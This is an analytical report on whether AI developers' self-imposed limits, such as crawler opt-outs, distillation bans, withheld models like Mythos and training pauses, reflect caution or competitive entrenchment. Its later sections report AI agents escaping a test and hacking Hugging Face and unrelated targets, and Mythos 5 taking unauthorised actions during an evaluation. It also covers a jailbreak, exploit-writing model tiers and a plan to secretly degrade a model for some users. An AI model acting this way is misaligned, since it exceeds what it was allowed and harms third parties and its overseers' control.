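Defaults matter just as much to the amount of data a developer gives up when it limits itself. All the major developers chose an opt-out, which lets them use any page unless the owner objects, so they lose only a small part of the web. If they had to ask first, they would probably lose most of it, including pages whose owners don't mind but would never answer.

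### What the closures cost a newcomer

A newcomer that respects the new restrictions seems to lose little general ability. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained two small models with 1.5 billion parameters each. One used an existing dataset of educational web pages, and the other used the same dataset without the 8% of text that came from pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025.

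The model trained on the reduced dataset averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 42.5% for the other model. A third model, whose training data also excluded pages from 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%. Other websites had often republished the facts on the excluded pages. The gap was larger in medicine, where a few big publishers supply much of the best text. Compliant models were also worse at spotting deliberately altered facts.

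These models were far smaller than frontier models, and a larger model can learn more of the rare facts that only one publisher has. The 8% figure may also be out of date. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from popular sites in the same dataset and found that more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that had barred Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025.

Licensing may hurt newcomers more than opt-outs do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that licensing agreements had led *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *The Washington Post*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* to allow OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns the *Journal* and *The Times*, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. A leader can pay for access it once had for free, but a small competitor may not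 be able to afford it.

### Facebook's face templates

In November 2021 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would shut down face recognition on Facebook and delete the templates of more than a billion people (Ortutay, 2021, *Facebook is ending its controversial face recognition system*). A template is a set of numbers that a model calculates from photos of someone's face. The system recognises people by comparing new photos with their templates.

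Computer Weekly reported that Facebook kept DeepFace, the model that powered the system, and did not rule out using face recognition in future products. *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (2021) quotes the AI scholar Kate Crawford criticising this at the time. Users' photos also stayed on the site, so Facebook could have calculated new templates if it changed its mind, whereas a competitor starting from nothing would have needed both the photos and a model. In October 2024 Meta began testing face recognition again, to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts.

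Facebook was under heavy legal pressure, though no court had ordered the deletion. In 2019 the FTC had restricted its use of face recognition and fined it $5 billion over its handling of personal data. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit over tagging people in photos without their consent, as *Facebook Doesn't See Your Face* recounts. A former employee had also just leaked damaging internal documents, and *Facebook is purging face recognition. Here's why I don't trust it* argues that the company needed a show of good faith.

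The deletion still helped users by ending automatic tagging and leaving no templates for hackers to steal or governments to demand. It changed Meta's competitive position much less because Meta kept the model.

### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Anthropic downloaded more than 7 million books from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, partly to use as training data, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The settlement uses August 10, 2022 as the download date, seven months before Anthropic launched Claude. By the time three authors sued in August 2024, Anthropic was one of the leading AI developers.

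In June 2025 the court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. Downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use, as National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) explains. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

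Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must destroy the files from the two libraries and every copy made from them within 30 days of final judgment, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It may keep its scanned copies, even of the same books. The agreement does not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model. In the agreement, Anthropic states that no part of the pirated collections was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially.

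If that is right, Claude never benefited from the files, so destroying them doesn't affect it. The statement doesn't rule out their use in internal research models, whose results could have influenced later products. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reported that it was unclear whether Anthropic had used the books for training at all.

Anthropic settled a lawsuit that could have bankrupted it, so the settlement was not restraint. But it did more than the voluntary limits to offset the advantage of moving early. Anthropic paid $3,000 a book, about a hundred times the price of a new hardback, which a newcomer may lawfully buy and scan. Anthropic could afford this because the payment came late. Days before the settlement filing, investors had valued the company at $183 billion, and the settlement cost less than 1% of that.

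### Bans on training with a model's outputs

AI developers also restrict the use of their own data. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use ChatGPT's answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude. These bans are meant to stop distillation, which is training one model on another's answers, and they do not limit the company that imposes them.

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation by the Chinese company. A year later it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, Just Security reported. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that February, the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts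 to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

- MiniMax had more than 13 million, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
- Moonshot had more than 3.4 million, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- DeepSeek had more than 150,000, some of which asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step.

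Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and similar records. It did not publish those records, so outsiders have to rely mostly on its word.

Critics call the American companies inconsistent for training their models on other people's writing without permission and then objecting when others train on theirs. Longpre and colleagues found that 45–55% of the text in the three public datasets came from websites whose terms of service restricted crawling or the use of their content, and that most crawlers ignored such terms. Some of those terms forbid using the content to build a competing service, as OpenAI's own terms do.

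The companies can reasonably reply that their customers agree to a contract, while a crawler usually visits a public page without accepting any terms. Customers have to open an account and accept the terms to use Claude, and Anthropic does not sell access in China. Creating thousands of accounts under false identities is also worse than ignoring a notice at the bottom of a web page. But this reply only addresses how developers obtained web text. It does not justify how they used that text, and it does not cover pirated books.

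Anthropic also argues that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. A developer can train a model on Claude's answers about programming without collecting its refusals to help with biological weapons. Anthropic offers no test results for this and says only that distilled models are "unlikely" to keep the safeguards. The developer could also add safeguards of its own. Still, the concern is plausible, and it would apply no matter who wrote the data Claude was originally trained on.

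Neither reply removes the commercial interest. A ban on distillation most benefits the company with the best model, because rivals have little reason to copy a worse one. Anthropic links the issue to export controls that "help maintain America's lead in AI". Companies further behind have been more permissive. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred developers from using the model's outputs to improve other language models, but Meta dropped that ban for Llama 3.1 in July 2024. DeepSeek expressly allowed distillation from R1. This pattern fits the entrenchment explanation better than the history of crawler opt-outs does.

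### Deleting the model as well as the data

The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to give up what they built with improperly obtained data. The clearest example is its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses, and had kept the photos of customers who closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts, the face data it had collected without consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with customers' photos.

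Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this a change of course, because earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms that drew much of their value from improperly obtained data. In 2022 the FTC also required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

Even deleting a model may come too late to undo the advantage it gave a company. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had released a new model, trained without Ever users' data, four months before the FTC announced the settlement. The company lost the old model but kept the customers and experience gained from selling it.

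An order of this kind would have to go further for a large language model. The developer would need records showing which models were trained on the disputed text, and would have to withdraw those models or retrain them without it. At the prices used earlier, each retraining run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million in computing alone. Developers also use older models to write or select training text for newer ones, so a newer model could keep some of the benefit without being trained on the disputed text itself. Researchers are working on methods for removing particular data from a trained model, known as unlearning. These would be a cheaper alternative to retraining if researchers could show that nothing important remained.

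A developer can limit itself at less expense by applying current objections to previously collected data before it trains its next model. The Swiss universities behind Apertus, a language model released in 2025, did this by removing pages from earlier years' crawls if the websites' robots.txt files disallowed them as of January 2025 (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The larger version, with 70 billion parameters, performed about as well as the best fully open models on tests in many languages.

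Apertus was a public research project far from the frontier, so it had no lead to protect and no valuable private archive to give up. A leading company would keep its current models and lose only some of the text for its next one. If Fan and colleagues' results hold at larger scale, the next model would lose little general ability. A leader that says it respects creators' wishes could show it by filtering its old archives in this way and letting an auditor check.

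## Who has held finished AI models back from use, and from what position?

OpenAI lost little money by holding back GPT-2, since it had no products to sell in 2019. More money was at stake in most later cases.

| Company and limit | Position at the time | What it gave up | How long the limit held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google keeps LaMDA from the public, 2021 | Dominant in search, at or near the front in language models | The chance to launch the first popular chatbot | 22 months | ChatGPT |
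| Anthropic keeps Claude from the public, 2022 | Start-up with about 50 staff and a strong model | Possibly the lead in consumer chatbots | About seven months | ChatGPT |
| IBM stops selling general-purpose face recognition, 2020 | Minor supplier | Little revenue | Since 2020 | Nothing so far |
| Amazon bars police from its face matching, 2020 | Large cloud company with a few known police customers | Some police sales | Since 2020 | Nothing so far |
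| Microsoft refuses to sell face recognition to US police, 2020 | Large cloud company with no such customers, by its own account | Future sales | Since 2020 | Nothing so far |
| Anthropic withholds its Mythos models, 2026 | Ahead in hacking ability | Part of a lead of several months | Four months | New safeguards |
| OpenAI restricts its cybersecurity models, 2026 | Close behind Anthropic | Little, since it sold the main model publicly | Since February 2026 | Nothing so far |

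### Google and LaMDA

Google presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. The company handled about nine in ten web searches worldwide and was one of the strongest developers of language models. Google did not let the public use LaMDA, except in a demonstration with a few set tasks that it opened to small groups in August 2022. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of the engineers behind the chatbot, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had pressed for a wider release and left after managers refused.

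OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. At a Google staff meeting that December, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk" of wrong answers, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to users in the US and Britain on March 21.

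The risk to Google's reputation was real. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google had not solved the problem of wrong answers between December and February, but the disadvantages of waiting had grown.

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because some of the new sales replace its own. Suppose a chatbot would earn $5 billion a year and take $8 billion a year away from search advertising. A search company that launches it loses $3 billion a year, while a start-up gains $5 billion. Once the start-up has launched, the search company loses much of the $8 billion anyway, so it does better by launching its own chatbot. Google had a lot of revenue to protect, having earned more than $160 billion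 from search advertising in 2022.

The delay therefore suited Google's main business, as the entrenchment explanation predicts. Google could also sustain it only while nobody else had a popular chatbot, which fits the slack explanation. The late-risk explanation fits less well, because the danger Google described was much the same when it dropped the limit. At most, the risk of embarrassment had fallen, because the public had become used to chatbots that make mistakes.

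### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Anthropic had no search business to protect and no product on sale when it held back the first Claude in 2022. According to Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, the company had about 50 employees when it finished training the model that summer. Amodei worried that releasing it would set off a race to build more dangerous systems, so he chose to continue internal safety tests instead. ChatGPT came out about three months later.

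This account comes mainly from Anthropic, but some of the evidence is older than the interviews. In April 2022 the company published a paper about a chat assistant with up to 52 billion parameters, so it had a working chatbot well before ChatGPT. In March 2023 it wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research. It said it was releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The TIME profile gives a slightly later date and a different emphasis, but in both versions Anthropic did not want to be the company that pushed public AI forward.

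The cost is harder to establish. Perrigo writes that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. According to NDTV, Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" on a podcast in 2026 and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Both judgments depend on hindsight. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview and did not expect it to succeed, so Anthropic's managers can hardly have known they were turning down billions. A costly signal is evidence of a company's intentions only to the extent that the company expected the cost when it acted. Anthropic might also have struggled to serve millions of free users, whereas OpenAI had Microsoft's money and computers. Still, a start-up of Anthropic's size needed publicity and investment, and it knew it was giving up some of both.

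Amodei thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months, but it may have gained less. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI and helped prompt the launch of ChatGPT. If so, the withheld model still added to the pressure to race, because rivals had heard about it.

Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, a week before Google opened Bard. Amodei reasoned that the race had already started, so waiting no longer prevented anything. A company that cared only about preventing a race would have released Claude then, but so would one worried about its market share.

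Whether Anthropic was ahead in 2022 depends on the measure. Perrigo calls it an underdog, the smallest and least well financed of the companies building frontier models. But Amodei says only a couple of other companies could then see how powerful such models were, so Anthropic may have been ahead in technology but far behind in money, staff and customers. The case shows that a company can hold a model back without having an established business, but it is weaker evidence that a company will do so when its technology is also behind.

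### Face recognition and the police

The limits on face recognition have lasted much longer. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. IBM's program had the highest error rate. Civil rights groups feared that similar errors in identifying people would lead to wrongful arrests, and their campaign gained force after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020.

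Three large companies responded within four days of one another:

- IBM told Congress on June 8 that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. The business had not brought in significant revenue, a person familiar with it told CNBC.
- Amazon announced on June 10 that police could not use its face recognition service, Rekognition, for one year, to give Congress time to pass a law. It had police customers, including a sheriff's office in Oregon. Organisations searching for missing children and victims of trafficking could continue to use the service.
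- Microsoft said on June 11 that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law regulated it. It also said that it had no such customers. Emails that the American Civil Liberties Union later obtained showed that Microsoft had tried to sell the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency.

In general, the companies with less to lose made stronger pledges. IBM left the face recognition market altogether, giving up very little. Microsoft, which had no police customers, made an open-ended promise not to sell to police. Amazon, which did have police customers, promised to stop for only a year. Specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, for which police work mattered much more, kept selling, which fits the pattern. Still, three pledges are too few to prove a rule, and Google had declined to sell general-purpose face recognition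 since 2018, well before the protests.

None of the three companies appears to have withdrawn its pledge, though the pledges are narrower than they first seemed. Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in May 2021. Its service terms apply the halt to police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, except in missing-person cases. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to find images containing nudity, weapons and explosives, which doesn't require matching faces. In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics system for the British government that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not a general-purpose product and would not serve mass surveillance.

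Microsoft's condition has proved the most durable because Congress has passed no such law. In 2024 the company also barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI Service for face recognition. These limits have outlasted those at Google and Anthropic by years, but they also cost less to keep, so their survival is weak evidence of how the same companies would treat a limit on an important product.

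### Mythos and how soon rivals matched it

Anthropic had much more at stake in 2026. Amodei wrote in an October post, which Constantin (2026) covers in *I take responsibility*, that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February. Fortune revealed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview in March after a data leak, and Anthropic announced the model on April 7. In the safety report published with it, called a system card, Anthropic wrote that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led the company to decide against a general release.

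According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave model access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable one.

Government testers confirmed that the model was a real advance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos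 could break into a well-protected company.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By then AISI had a newer version of Mythos, which succeeded 6 times and was also the first model to finish a second, harder simulation. Ten attempts are too few to be confident that Mythos was better at the 32-step attack, but the second simulation suggests that it was still somewhat ahead.

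OpenAI also limited access, in a different way. It began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February and in April offered a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. When asked to write a working attack on a known software flaw, the public version of GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a harmless alternative, while the version for verified defenders writes the attack. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is available only to selected defenders of critical infrastructure, will also run the attack against a live target. OpenAI did not expect this version to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5, because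 it had mainly trained the model to refuse less.

Anthropic had withheld the entire model, while OpenAI sold its model and withheld only the most dangerous uses. OpenAI, a rival with similar ability, adopted similar precautions and began before Anthropic announced Mythos, which is evidence for the late-risk explanation. The difference in strictness fits the slack explanation, since the company that was further ahead held back more. OpenAI may also have been less strict because its safeguards were ready sooner. Willison quotes Anthropic saying in April that it wanted to offer Mythos-class models widely once it had tested new safeguards on a weaker model.

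Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9. It is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When a Fable user asks about certain subjects in cybersecurity or biology, a filter passes the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's early data showed that at least 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the filter, Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

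Amodei writes that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Testing would have taken up some of the four months between February and June anyway. A more cautious measure of the lost time is the almost seven weeks when the public could buy GPT-5.5 but no Mythos-class model. Even then, Anthropic may have kept part of its lead, since Fable 5 made GPT-5.5 "feel small and dumb", according to *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* in the business newsletter Stratechery.

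### What the US government imposed

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

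| Dates in 2026 | Limit | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 to June 9 | Only chosen partners can use a Mythos-class model | Anthropic |
| From May 7 | Only vetted defenders can use GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI |
| June 12 to July 1 | Fable 5 is unavailable, as is Mythos 5 until its partial return on June 26 | The US government for foreign nationals, and Anthropic for everyone else in order to comply |
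| June 26 to July 9 | Only approved partners can use GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| From July 1 | Only vetted organisations can use Mythos models | Anthropic |

The government seems to have been concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find such flaws too. Stratechery reported that the warning had apparently come from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers.

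On June 26 the government let more than 100 US companies and institutions use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that the administration had approved (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). OpenAI said it was responding to a government request and that this should not become the default. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary government vetting of new models for up to 30 days. OpenAI's compliance is poor evidence of restraint because the request, though not legally binding, came two weeks after the government had forced a rival's best model off the market.

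The government lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with officials on procedures for later releases, 9to5Mac reported. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

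Anthropic objected to the order, although it favours giving the government power to block unsafe models and so had seemed to want orders of this kind. It replied that such a power needs a fair and transparent legal process with technical evidence, and that the June letter gave no details of the security concern. The objection is reasonable, though it also matched Anthropic's commercial interest in getting its newest product back on sale.

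### Safety and the other explanations

Some sceptics thought Anthropic limited Mythos because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. In May, Lee (2026) noted in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic's reliability problems had made this accusation louder. Anthropic has said its only motive was safety.

Prices give the sceptics some support. Partners paid $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. In June, Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, still twice the price of Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview's April price reflected the cost of running the model, a general release could have overloaded Anthropic's computers, though Anthropic could have managed a shortage through high prices or usage limits. Scarce computing may have contributed to the delay in the spring. But it can't explain why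 Anthropic has continued to restrict Mythos since June, because the company sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable and blocks only particular uses.

Publicity is another possible motive. An article reposted by Low (2026) accepts that Mythos was a real development but calls it "clever marketing" to tell customers that a product is too strong for them. Anthropic had good reason to want attention, since it filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before it launched Fable 5. AISI's results show that the company did not invent the danger, but it may also have enjoyed the attention. The safeguards are harder to explain as marketing because they annoy paying customers by blocking some harmless requests. Anthropic also began to keep customers' data for 30 days, even for businesses it had promised no storage.

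Publicity that exaggerates a danger to impress customers may also alarm regulators. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's technology council, complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", O'Brien reported. Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the increased government scrutiny.

Selling to selected customers could also have been good business. Several launch partners are large technology companies that Anthropic would like to keep as customers, and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got a powerful tool before smaller competitors. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free credits, about $2 million each if the first fifty or so organisations shared them equally. It probably gave up more revenue by not selling the model to the public than it earned from this group. The commercial benefit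 more likely came from close relationships with important customers and from making the model harder for rivals to distil.

The clearest evidence for entrenchment is a different limit in Fable 5. Stratechery reported that Anthropic planned to make the model secretly less effective for people working on frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that helping with such work could speed up developers with weaker safeguards. After criticism, it changed the policy so that these requests go openly to Opus 4.8. The limit still falls mainly on Anthropic's competitors, while the company continues to use its own models to build new ones. Unlike a block on hacking, this limit protects Anthropic's lead even if the safety argument is wrong.

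According to Stratechery, Anthropic sincerely believes its safety reasons, which also suit its business. On this view, sincerity is only limited reassurance to outsiders, because people who trust their own motives may not notice when those motives lead them to a convenient answer. This explanation fits the evidence better than pure marketing or pure caution does, but it is hard to test because it is consistent with nearly any decision that benefits the company.

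### How far access has widened

Anthropic expanded access to Mythos in stages. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the original group, and security teams and life scientists can now apply through verification programmes. The public can use the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with blocks on dangerous subjects. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

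In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, Constantin reported. That was six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and eight months after Anthropic first had the model. Anthropic has kept its vetting since then, as one would expect if it still considered the capability dangerous. But the newest Mythos is also stronger than the one rivals were catching up with. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore has not yet had to decide whether to keep a model restricted after everyone else has an equally good one.

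## What does it cost a leading company to slow its training and research?

While Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, it could still use the model in its own research. A company that slows the training of its next model may lose more, because it risks falling behind in building later models too. How much it loses depends largely on what its researchers do during the slowdown.

### The 2023 pause letter

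In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on shared safety rules. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. According to Lawfare, none could be confident that the others would pause too.

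How much a developer would have lost from such a limit depended on how close it was to GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to stop where it was, but nobody could have overtaken it for six months. Rivals could have narrowed the gap by continuing to train weaker models, but they probably would not have closed it, since GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for almost a year. OpenAI might also have lost less than the letter implied, because Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

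Developers that were further behind could sign the letter while giving up almost nothing. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed it, and his company released its first language models a month later. They had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than GPT-4, so they were well within the proposed limit.

Elon Musk also signed the letter, about two weeks after registering a new AI company, xAI, which he announced in July. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November. By xAI's own tests, Grok-1 was better than GPT-3.5 but worse than GPT-4, so it would have been allowed even if the pause had still been in force. The limit Musk called for would have stopped OpenAI while leaving his own company free to catch up.

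Musk had also warned about the dangers of AI for years, and many other signatories were academics with no company to protect. His commercial interest doesn't prove he was insincere. But calls for restraint from companies that are behind need discounting as well, because those companies gain from a limit that stops the leader.

Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time, and Amodei did not support the pause. A six-month freeze at GPT-4's level might have helped Anthropic catch up. But *TechCrunch* reported that April that the company wanted to raise billions of dollars and build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, so the freeze could soon have held Anthropic back.

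### The calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic's position had changed by 2026. On June 5 it called for the leading laboratories to slow down together but did not offer to slow down alone, according to a timeline by The Next Web. It had filed for a stock market listing on June 1. Anthropic did not have a clear lead among publicly available models until it released Fable 5 on June 9, but it had been using Mythos-class models internally since February and had good reason to think it was already ahead when it made the proposal.

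The employees' petition followed in late July. Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The 1,224 signatories wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition.

Support was strongest at Anthropic, where 9.8% of employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. These percentages are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Anthropic's employees may have thought their company could better withstand a slowdown because it was in the lead, but Anthropic has also long recruited people who worry about AI risk, and signing was easier at a company whose chief executive had signed.

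About a week before the statement, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also introduced tools that alert its security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and automatically pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert within that time.

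By mid-August the two companies seemed to have swapped roles. OpenAI adopted new precautions because its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had just concluded, in a 186-page risk report, that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards. But it decided against releasing an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

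About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that around 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing new features, and researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, worked on safeguards instead. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual job.

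### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

On September 12 Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, in which a group of agents had hacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

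- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
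- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who make a slowdown easier to verify but do not cause one. The other steps depended on rivals or governments.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk had endorsed only the general idea, and agreeing on details is harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every frontier developer to accept one. OpenAI had also opposed some binding rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. The Trump administration also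 objected to a pause, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the United States could not pause because China would not.

The administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also leaves room for later laws. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei said it was only a start.

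Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, accepted the same terms as the leaders. When companies in such different positions accept a limit on the same day, it probably isn't much of a burden to any of them.

On the day of the signing, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it had another way to raise money. Anthropic went ahead with its listing on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Eleven days later, Amodei published a second essay on pacing and announced new limits on Anthropic's own work.

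### What Anthropic gave up in November

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. The delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary caution than the summer pauses, which OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed anyway to repair their systems.

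A six-week delay can reduce a company's sales as well as slow its technical progress. In the earlier example of a leader with $10 billion in annual revenue, a new model that raised revenue by 10% would bring in about $115 million in six weeks. The company would lose more if customers moved to a rival's newer model and stayed there.

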